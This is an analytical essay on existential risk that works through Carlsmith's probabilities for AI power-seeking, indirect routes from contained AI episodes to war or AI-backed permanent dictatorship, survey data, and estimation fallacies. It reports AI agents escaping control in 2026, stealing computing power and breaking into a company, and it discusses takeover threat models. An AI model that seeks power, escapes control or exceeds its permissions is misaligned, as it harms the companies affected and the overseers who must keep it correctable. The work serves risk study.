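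Survivors trying to rebuild industry would have less fuel to start with, because people have already extracted much of the coal and oil that simple tools can reach. But they could salvage metal from ruined cities, and they would know that engines and vaccines were possible. Brazil still makes some of its iron with charcoal, so an industrial society can do some of its work without coal, though making charcoal uses a lot of forest. Scarce fuel seems more likely to slow recovery than to prevent it.

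People might also rebuild a richer world with worse values. Some researchers think the values that came with industrial society are fragile, and that a second industrial society might, for example, keep slavery or never become democratic. Ord mentions this argument without relying on it. The new society could also be better than the present one, and nobody has a good way to estimate the odds.

A second disaster could also strike while people are still weak from the first. Ord is sceptical of such "double catastrophes" because two unrelated events that each have a 1 in 100 chance of happening have only a 1 in 10,000 chance of both happening. His objection is weaker when one disaster causes the other. A commenter on the EA Forum post about nuclear risk describes a war in which a state releases a secret stock of biological weapons just as its enemies lose their defences against disease.

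Collapses could also recur over centuries. If humanity had a 90% chance of recovering each time, it would have only a 59% chance of recovering from five in a row.

A collapse caused by failing computers should be easier to recover from than Rodriguez's worst case, because it would leave the soil, the mines and many people's practical skills intact. There is good evidence that some people would survive almost any such collapse, but it is conjecture that they would never rebuild, or would rebuild something much worse.

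### Lasting dictatorship

A dictatorship that grew out of emergency rule would count as an existential catastrophe only if it controlled most of the world and lasted indefinitely, and no regime has come close to doing both.

In *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan examined what had ended the most controlling regimes of the twentieth century. Nazi Germany lost a war. The Soviet Union and China became less repressive after Stalin and Mao died and less committed successors took over. Popular revolts did not bring down Hitler, Stalin or Mao. Caplan concluded that succession was the main weakness of totalitarian rule, and that freer and richer countries made this weakness worse by showing a regime's leaders what they were missing.

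Caplan's personal guess was that there was a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government would arise within the next thousand years and last for at least another thousand. He would lower this to 0.1% if the number of independent countries did not fall, and raise it to 25% if only one country remained. The gap between these guesses shows how much he thinks the risk depends on whether any place remains outside the regime's control.

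A dictatorship can survive succession. North Korea's ruling family has passed power from father to son twice and kept tight control. But North Korea has richer neighbours, and information about them gets into the country.

*AGI and Lock-in* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, argues that advanced AI could remove the weaknesses Caplan describes. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do roughly everything people can. When a dictator dies, power normally passes to someone whose goals may differ, but a regime could store the dictator's goals in an AI system and keep exact copies in many places. If one copy became corrupted, comparing it with the others would reveal the error. With loyal AI systems in place of soldiers and officials, the regime would have less to fear from a revolt, and if it already dominated the world, it would face no foreign army.

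Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman conclude that an institution of this kind, backed by most of the world's economic and military power, could pursue the same goals for millions of years and perhaps trillions. Their claim is mostly about "feasibility as opposed to likelihood", a phrase of theirs that the writer of the EA Forum post quoted to one of them while discussing nuclear risk. The writer would not be surprised if the chance of a nuclear war leading to permanent AI-supported rule this century were below 1 in 100 million. That co-author replied that the possibility isn't remote, particularly if the Chinese Communist Party led the development of AGI. Neither gave a calculation, and both agreed that researchers had published little on the subject.

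The argument for permanence depends on the regime making its AI reliably loyal, which developers cannot yet do. A regime that tried and failed might lose power to its own AI in a direct takeover. Even loyal systems might disagree about what a dead ruler would have wanted in a situation he never imagined. A living ruler could also change his mind, or share power among several people who later fell out.

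History supports Caplan's view that the deaths of leaders and pressure from outside have limited how long dictatorships last. Advanced AI could plausibly weaken both limits, but no one has tested this. The Soviet Union lasted 69 years, so its record and those of similar regimes give little guidance about a government meant to last a million years.

### How war could make later AI more dangerous

A war can cause permanent harm even if the world recovers from it, because people may build much more capable AI before the recovery is complete. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, argues that a war between great powers would probably not be an existential catastrophe itself but could make one caused by AI more likely. Former enemies would find it harder to agree on limits and would compete more intensely over technology. In the race model by Armstrong and colleagues,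 greater enmity leads developers to take fewer precautions.

A war could also change who builds the most powerful AI. A researcher who co-wrote the lock-in paper describes a war with Russia that ruins NATO countries' economies and their supply of computer chips, leaving China dominant as AGI arrives. He thinks this would make permanent dictatorship considerably more likely. His argument doesn't depend on the largest estimates of nuclear winter, because the destruction of the warring countries would be enough.

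Judging by Ord's estimates, these indirect effects matter more than the direct ones. He told 80,000 Hours that removing any possibility of great-power war would cut total existential risk over the next century by about a tenth. He puts the total at 1 in 6, so the reduction is about 1 in 60, or about 17 times the risk he attributes to nuclear war itself. Part of that reduction comes from removing the fear of war, which leads states to build weapons and refuse to cooperate even in peacetime. An AI episode that left two great powers more hostile to each other could therefore add to existential risk without starting a war.

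But in some cases even the direction of the effect is uncertain. Factories in Taiwan make most of the world's advanced chips, and a war that destroyed them could delay AI by years. McAleese guesses that each extra year of safety research before superintelligence arrives would lower the risk from superintelligence by about one percentage point. He estimates that each year of delay would also add about 0.003 points of risk from nuclear war, asteroids and similar dangers. If those guesses are right, a ten-year delay would lower the total risk by nearly ten points.

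That benefit would depend on safety researchers being able to keep working during a war and its aftermath. The calculation also leaves out new dangers such as engineered pandemics. McAleese thinks these dangers together could be about as great a risk as AI. Governments might also rush to catch up once the factories reopened.

Survivors of a war might also become more cautious. Governments founded the United Nations after the Second World War, and no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. But governments also founded the League of Nations after the First World War, and a worse war began about twenty years later.

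Ord's estimate of a tenth is a judgement made without a detailed model. Risk factors also overlap, so researchers can't simply add up separate estimates for war, climate change and weak institutions. Robert Wiblin, one of Ord's interviewers, adds that extra steps can make a story feel more likely by making it vivid, even though each one makes it less likely. A story in which an escaped AI agent leads to a false accusation, a war and a careless AI race has this problem.

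The best supported part of the argument is that hostile states find it harder to cooperate. How much this would change the chance of a later AI catastrophe is conjecture, and there is even less evidence about wars that begin with an AI episode. The EA Forum post's writer knew of little research on how a minor AI catastrophe would affect later AI risk.

The effect also depends on how soon much more capable AI arrives. If it is decades away, former enemies would have time to rebuild trust and make new agreements. If it is only a few years away and the chip factories survive, they might build it while they still see each other as enemies.

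## Counting indirect routes in probability estimates

People can estimate the risk from AI directly or by combining smaller estimates. Carlsmith took the second approach and multiplied the probabilities of six premises. The premises describe AI systems that take power and keep it, so his estimate leaves out catastrophes that begin with a contained episode. Whether this omission matters depends on how often such episodes happen and how much each one changes the risk.

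### Carlsmith's probabilities

In April 2021 Carlsmith gave the premises these probabilities, each conditional on the ones before it.

| Premise, in brief | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Powerful AI that plans is possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| Incentives to build it are strong | 80% | 52% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than tempting unsafe ones | 40% | 20.8% |
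| Unintended power-seeking has a high impact, such as $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| It permanently disempowers nearly everyone | 40% | 5.4% |
| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

In May 2022 he raised the total to more than 10%, without giving new figures for the separate premises. Both totals are now dated, and he never held them firmly. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to 40%. Even his central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood.

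Carlsmith calls estimates of this kind lower bounds, because power-seeking AI could cause an existential catastrophe even if not all six premises are true. For example, he notes that a developer might accidentally release a dangerous system that nobody found attractive to use, researchers might build one out of curiosity without strong incentives, or a system might seek power despite lacking some of the abilities in the first premise. He would add "a percentage point or two" for such cases.

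None of his examples is an indirect route. Another footnote leaves out catastrophes that don't centre on misaligned power-seeking, such as those in which AI gives power to the wrong people. Neither footnote covers a war that follows a contained episode, since it starts with misaligned power-seeking but doesn't end with an AI system in charge. His extra point or two therefore doesn't account for indirect routes.

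The 5.1% figure is a lower bound only in the sense that a catastrophe is at least as likely as the one route to it that the premises describe. If Carlsmith's probabilities for the premises are too high, 5.1% could still overestimate the total probability of catastrophe.

### What a contained episode adds

Carlsmith's probabilities for the first four premises multiply to 13.5%. In 60% of those cases, or 8.1% overall, AI systems seek power with a high impact but do not disempower humanity by 2070. This is more likely than disempowerment, which has a 5.4% chance.

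That 8.1% includes cases in which people would not fully reverse the damage. Carlsmith considers cases in which they cannot remove a misaligned system, or are unwilling to do what removing it would take, and end up sharing power with it. He thinks such a situation would be dire and might not last, because a system with long-term goals would have reason to keep gaining power. Other takeovers might still be unfinished in 2070. If his probabilities are right, 8.1% is therefore an upper limit on the probability of a high-impact episode that people contain.

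If the whole 8.1% counts as contained, the risk that these episodes add is

8.1% × (chance of existential catastrophe with the episode − chance without it)

Suppose the chance is 15% with the episode and 10% without it (both figures are invented). That difference of 5 percentage points raises the total by about 0.4 points, from 5.1% to about 5.5%. Doubling the total would take a difference of about 63 points. If the episode works mainly as a warning, the difference is negative and the total falls.

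Carlsmith's figures already include part of that benefit, though. He doubts that the damage would grow into disempowerment partly because the world might start responding effectively. Subtracting that part again for takeovers before 2070 would count it twice.

The chance of existential catastrophe without the episode is also easy to get wrong, because worlds that suffer a trillion-dollar AI failure are probably worse at AI safety than worlds that don't. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the chance is 12% in worlds with such an episode and 4% in the others. If the first group would have had a 9% chance even without the episode, the episode accounts for only 3 of the 8 percentage points of difference between the two groups.

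The 63 points come entirely from the last two premises. If q is the chance that high-impact power-seeking disempowers humanity and r is the chance that this is an existential catastrophe, then the indirect risk equals the direct risk when the difference is

q × r / (1 − q)

The first four premises cancel out, because both kinds of risk depend on them equally. The table keeps r at 95% and varies q.

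| Chance that high-impact power-seeking disempowers humanity | Difference at which indirect risk equals direct risk |
|---|---|
| 5% | 5 points |
| 10% | 11 points |
| 20% | 24 points |
| 40% (Carlsmith) | 63 points |
| 50% | 95 points |

People who doubt that AI could take over should therefore give indirect routes a larger share of whatever risk they accept. In 2023 the company Good Judgment asked superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records, about the same premises. Their combined answers were 80%, 90%, 58%, 25%, 5% and 40%. The first four multiply to 10.4%. The fifth implies that power-seeking stops short of disempowerment in 95% of those cases, which gives a probability of 9.9%.

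The superforecasters' combined estimate for all six premises together was 1%. Multiplying their combined answers for each premise gives only 0.2%, because combining answers premise by premise is different from combining each person's total. A 5-point difference would add 0.5 points, raising the 1% estimate by half, and a difference of about 10 points would double it.

Some of these inputs are out of date. By late 2026 the leading developers were selling AI agents that plan and act, so the first two premises look much more likely to be true than they did in 2021. If we raise both to 95% as an illustration and keep Carlsmith's other figures, the chance of high-impact power-seeking that stops short of disempowerment is 14.1%, and the chance of existential catastrophe by takeover is 8.9%. A 5-point difference would then add 0.7 points.

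### How large the difference could be

Ord estimates a 5% chance of a full-scale nuclear war and a 2% chance that such a war would end humanity's potential. These estimates put a rough limit on the risk from one indirect route. An episode that made the war certain would add only 1.9 percentage points through the war's direct effects, and one that raised the chance of war by 10 percentage points would add 0.2. Multiplying 0.2 percentage points by 8.1% gives about 1 in 6,000.

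Anyone who thinks the difference is 5 points must therefore either reject Ord's 2% or expect most of the harm to come from other, slower effects, such as a more hostile AI race or a permanent dictatorship. These effects have the least evidence, so the largest part of a 5-point difference would be the hardest to defend.

### Many small episodes

No episode of 2026 came near $1 trillion in damage, and the six premises give smaller episodes no separate place. Small episodes could still matter if there are enough of them. If each of n episodes has the same independent chance p of setting off an existential catastrophe, the chance that at least one does so is

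1 − (1 − p)^n

California alleges about 80 losses of control at OpenAI. If the world had 80 episodes a year from 2027 through 2070, there would be 3,520 in total.

| Chance per episode | Chance that at least one of 3,520 sets off a catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 30% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 3.5% |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.35% |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.035% |

The chance that an episode leads to catastrophe could be anywhere from alarming to negligible, and past episodes do little to narrow that range. Eighty episodes without a catastrophe would rule out only chances above about 1 in 27 per episode, at the usual 95% confidence level. Narrowing the range further requires judgement about how an episode could lead to disaster. Most episodes may be trivial, and nearly all the risk could come from a few intrusions into military or nuclear networks.

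Insurers have a standard way of adding up losses from many events, the compound Poisson process, which Carpenter and colleagues use as a starting point. The total loss by time t is

X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t)

where N(t) is the number of events so far and each Z is the loss from one event. In the basic version, events arrive at a constant average rate and every loss is a separate draw from the same distribution. With 80 events a year and an average loss of $1 million, the expected loss is $80 million a year.

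Whether an estimate allows for small episodes leading to disasters depends on the distribution of losses it assumes. The simplest case Carpenter and colleagues mention is an exponential distribution. Under it, the chance that an event costs at least 1,400 times the average is e^(−1400), which is effectively zero. This model therefore effectively rules out a million-dollar break-in setting off a billion-dollar blackout, let alone a war. Carpenter and colleagues go on to a more general model, and stress that nobody can specify the distribution of losses without some idea of what could go wrong.

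The assumption of independence can also fail, for example because episodes share an unknown level of danger. Suppose there are 1,000 episodes, each with an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of setting off a catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe is 9.5%. Suppose instead there is a 10% chance that the world is fragile and each episode has a 1 in 1,000 chance of setting off a catastrophe, and a 90% chance that episodes are harmless. The average chance per episode is the same, but the chance of at least one catastrophe falls to 6.3% overall, and is 63% if the world is fragile.

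If episodes are dangerous mainly during international crises, additional episodes add less risk once they are common. With 80 episodes a year at random times, a two-week crisis has a 95% chance of coinciding with at least one. Doubling the number of episodes raises this only to 99.8%. A second episode in the same crisis could still make matters worse, but at these rates the risk depends more on how many crises occur than on whether an episode coincides with one.

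Earlier episodes also affect later ones. Developers may fix the flaw that caused the first ten, which makes the eleventh less likely, and a government that has seen 50 stray AI agents may be slower to blame an enemy for the next intrusion.

### The multiple stage fallacy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, uses the term "multiple stage fallacy" for making almost any event look unlikely by dividing it into many stages, giving each a moderate probability and multiplying these into a tiny number. If Carlsmith had set each of his six probabilities 10% below its correct value, for example, his final estimate would be only 53% of the correct one.

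The multiplication is correct, since the chance that A, B and C all happen is the chance of A, times the chance of B given A, times the chance of C given both. The dispute is over whether people can estimate the later probabilities well. By the fifth premise, they have to imagine a world in which four uncertain things have already happened, including an AI failure that does immense damage. Someone who thought that failure unlikely should conclude that their general picture of AI was wrong and raise their other estimates too, which people often find hard to do.

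Carlsmith acknowledges the problem but replies that using fewer stages can hide how many things must go right, or wrong, for a prediction to come true. He checked his estimate with a three-premise version, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, which multiply to about 5%. This matches his original estimate, but the match is weak support because he was trying to keep his numbers consistent and was already used to thinking in six steps.

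The shorter version also goes straight from "unsafe systems are tempting" to "unsafe systems disempower humanity", so it no longer has a separate step for a trillion-dollar failure that people survive. The four-step version in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (Hadshar, 2023) lacks this step too. It goes from capable AI to misalignment, then power-seeking, then disempowerment. Shortening the argument may make its total more reliable, but it makes contained episodes easier to overlook. Hadshar also wrote that there were no public examples of misaligned power-seeking in AI systems, but the events of July 2026 have made that out of date.

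Some critics of the argument state its premises without the conditions. Thorstad (2026) does this in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* and notes the change. It is harmless for his purpose, which is to ask whether the arguments for the premises succeed, and he does not multiply any probabilities. But multiplying the unconditional probabilities would be a serious error. If each premise can be true only when the earlier ones are, the unconditional probabilities are the running products in Carlsmith's table (65%, 52%, 20.8% and so on). Multiplying those six gives about 1 in 38,000, which is nearly 2,000 times too low.

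Thorstad's main objection is that an agent may find power useful without being willing to do whatever it takes to get it. He would find money useful, he says, but would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. The argument for catastrophe works only if AI systems would want power so much that they would accept the permanent disempowerment of humanity to get it. He finds that neither the informal arguments nor the leading mathematical ones establish this.

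This objection weakens the case for expecting a takeover more than the case for expecting contained episodes. An agent with some scruples might still steal computing power or break into a company, as the July agents did, without trying to take over the world. If Thorstad is right, fewer systems would seek power at all, which lowers both the direct and the indirect risk, but the direct risk falls more.

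Indirect routes are especially vulnerable to the multiple stage fallacy because their chains are long. The route from an intrusion to a war had five steps, and going from war to global catastrophe and then to permanent loss adds two more. If someone gives each of the seven steps a 30% chance, the product is 0.02%. At 40% each, it is 0.16%, about seven times as high, and few people could tell which of the two guesses was better.

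*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage fallacy*, a post on the EA Forum, warns of the opposite mistake, which is overestimating a probability by adding up many separate ways something could happen. Suppose someone lists ten independent routes from an AI episode to disaster and gives each 2%, because anything lower feels dismissive. The chance of at least one is then about 18%. If the right figure for each is 0.2%, the correct total is about 2%. An estimate of indirect risk multiplies along each route and then adds across routes, so it can contain both mistakes, and there is no reason to expect them to cancel.

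In *Dissolving AI Risk*, Bates raises a different problem with multiplying uncertain probabilities. He argues that low-risk worlds are more likely than people think, because one low probability anywhere in the chain makes the whole product low. Suppose two premises each have a true probability that is equally likely to be 10% or 90%. Each probability averages 50%, and if the two are unrelated, their product averages 25%. But the true product is 1%, 9%, 9% or 81%, with equal chances, so the risk is below 10% in three cases out of four.

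That result depends on the premises being unrelated. If both are always high together or low together, the true product is either 1% or 81%, and the average rises to 41%. Carlsmith drew random values for his premises and found a narrower range of totals, but he warns that this missed some correlations. Steps in an indirect route probably share causes too. For instance, governments that distrust each other are more likely both to blame the wrong country for an intrusion and to retaliate. Treating those two steps as unrelated will make the risk estimate too low.

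### AI risk or war risk

If an AI agent enters a nuclear warning network and two countries go to war over it, an AI researcher might count the war as AI risk, and a nuclear weapons specialist might count it as war risk. Either choice is reasonable, but adding the two experts' totals counts the war twice.

Suppose the chance of an existential catastrophe is 5% from AI takeover and 1% from nuclear war, and that AI episodes set off a fifth of those wars. An AI researcher who includes these wars reports 5.2%, and a nuclear specialist reports 1%. Their figures add up to 6.2%, but the true total is 6% (ignoring the slight chance of both disasters) because the sum counts the AI-triggered wars twice. The error is small here, but it grows with each further estimate that includes the same wars, as one for cyberattacks might.

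Carpenter and colleagues point out that a probability calculation needs events that people can describe and that do not overlap. "AI risk" and "war risk" overlap because AI could trigger a war. One solution is to sort catastrophes by what directly causes the loss, such as a war or an AI takeover, and to record separately what triggered them. Specialists in either risk could then find a war that AI triggered, and nobody would count it twice.

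Many researchers instead decide which catastrophes to count by considering what could have prevented them. *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (Clarke, Carlier and Schuett, 2021) defines an existential catastrophe due to AI as one that people could have avoided by developing, using or governing AI differently. The definition includes wars in which AI was a decisive risk factor. A reader objected that it also seems to include a nuclear war in 2050 that safe, highly capable AI would have prevented if anyone had built it by then. The survey's organisers replied that they had meant to include such cases but should have told the respondents so.

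Under a definition that broad, catastrophes due to AI might include some in which AI did nothing. Counting by prevention also produces shares that add up to more than 100%. If a war needed both a stray AI agent and a hotline that nobody answered, fixing either would have prevented it, so the war counts in full toward both shares. The shares are still useful for deciding what to fix, as long as no one adds them together.

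An overview of "misuse risks" from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation, separates catastrophes due to human decisions, such as a war of extinction fought with obedient AI, from accidents, such as a takeover by misaligned AI. A war that follows a contained episode belongs partly to each group, because an accident with AI started it and human decisions caused most of the damage.

Human dictatorship raises a similar problem. Carlsmith's fifth premise requires the permanent disempowerment of nearly all of humanity, and "nearly" allows for a ruler and a small group of allies. A government that used emergency powers after an AI episode to make itself permanent could therefore produce the outcome he describes. It would still fall outside the premise, which requires that misaligned power-seeking by AI grow until it disempowers people. His footnote also excludes AI that gives power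 to the wrong human beings.

The boundary would be unclear if nobody could tell who was in charge. A dictator who depended on AI advisers for every decision might believe they were loyal even if they were pursuing their own goals. The case would satisfy Carlsmith's premise if the advisers were steering him, but not if they were obeying him. Everyone else would lose about as much control either way. An estimate of total existential risk should include each case once, regardless of its label.

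### What surveys asked

Clarke, Carlier and Schuett are among the few who have asked researchers about AI and war separately from takeover. In August 2020 they sent a questionnaire to 135 people working on AI safety and governance, and 75 replied. The respondents assumed that an existential catastrophe due to AI had happened and estimated the chance that each of several scenarios was the cause.

Three scenarios involved AI systems taking control or pursuing the wrong goals until people lost their influence. A fourth was deliberate misuse. The fifth was a war between humans, made worse by AI, in which people's deliberate actions were the immediate cause of the catastrophe. A war over a misunderstood AI intrusion would fit the fifth scenario.

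The median answer for each of the five scenarios was between 10% and 12.5%, and the median for "other scenarios" was 20%. The median respondent gave the three scenarios about AI control 50% in total. The median for war was therefore about a fifth to a quarter of that total. If the same ratio held for Carlsmith's 5.1%, AI-related war would add 1 to 1.3 percentage points. Contained episodes would account for only part of this, since AI could also contribute to a war through new weapons or an arms race.

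This comparison is rough because it mixes medians from one group with one person's estimate, and the survey's scenarios could overlap. The respondents also disagreed widely, and every scenario received 70% or more from at least one person. The median respondent rated their own confidence at 2 on a scale from 0 to 6. The survey is now six years old, and its respondents had never seen an AI agent break into another company. It is better evidence that researchers took war seriously than of how likely war is.

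The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, asked about catastrophe and extinction separately in a 2022 tournament. It defined a catastrophe as an event that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. These were the median estimates for the period up to 2100:

| Cause | Group | Catastrophe | Extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | Superforecasters | 2.1% | 0.38% |
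| AI | Specialists | 12% | 3% |
| Nuclear weapons | Superforecasters | 4% | 0.07% |
| Nuclear weapons | Specialists | 8% | 0.55% |
| All causes | Superforecasters | 9% | 1% |
| All causes | Specialists | 20% | 6% |

The superforecasters' figures imply that about 1 in 6 AI catastrophes would end in extinction, but only about 1 in 50 nuclear ones. *The Extinction Tournament*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, suggests that participants may have given AI the highest extinction risk because it can deliberately hunt down survivors. If a contained AI episode set off a nuclear war, no AI would be hunting the survivors, so the nuclear ratio is the right one for estimating how often such a war would lead to extinction, even if the war is counted as an AI catastrophe.

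The essay also compares the totals with Ord's estimate of about 16%, which it treats as a chance of extinction. His figure is for existential catastrophe, a broader category that includes outcomes such as a permanent dictatorship that killed few people. Neither column of the tournament's results would include that outcome, so the gap between his estimate and the forecasters' is smaller than it looks.

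All these estimates predate the attack on Hugging Face. None of them isolates the chance that a contained episode of AI power-seeking would later lead to an existential catastrophe.

### Pathway models

Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, maps how harm could develop without quantifying it. Each map runs from a hazard through an event to the consequences. Chin covers six risks, including cyberattacks, sudden loss of control and conflict between states, and sorts them by features such as whether anyone intended the harm.

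One of those features is whether the harm is first-order or second-order. If AI puts many people out of work, the unemployment is a first-order effect, and the political unrest that follows is a second-order one. Chin says that writers on AI risk often neglect second-order effects. He classes only one of the six, conflict between states, as purely second-order. In his example, an AI race makes countries more hostile until a minor event, which could be almost anything, starts a war.

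A contained episode could be that trigger, but no single map shows the whole route from such an episode to catastrophe. The map for sudden loss of control runs directly from a superintelligent system to human extinction, with no branch in which people regain control and then fight each other. Chin's map for cyberattacks lists international conflict among the possible consequences, but it covers only intentional attacks, and nobody at OpenAI intended the one in July. A reader would have to join several maps to describe an indirect catastrophe. Chin accepts that real risks interact in this way and that each map shows only one scenario.

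He assigns no probabilities, so his maps cannot supply the missing difference in the calculation. They can help someone find the steps that need an estimate and the places where people could stop the sequence. For a war over AI, he suggests managing relations between states, because changing the AI systems would do less to calm an existing rivalry.

Describing how a disaster could happen also does not show that it is likely. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, argues that someone who claims a serious existential risk from AI must show not only a possible pathway but also that people could not easily fix the problem. He was writing about AI systems that seek power, but the same standard should apply to indirect routes. If a phone call between two governments would reliably prevent a war after a stray agent's intrusion, the estimate should depend heavily on how likely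 someone is to make the call.
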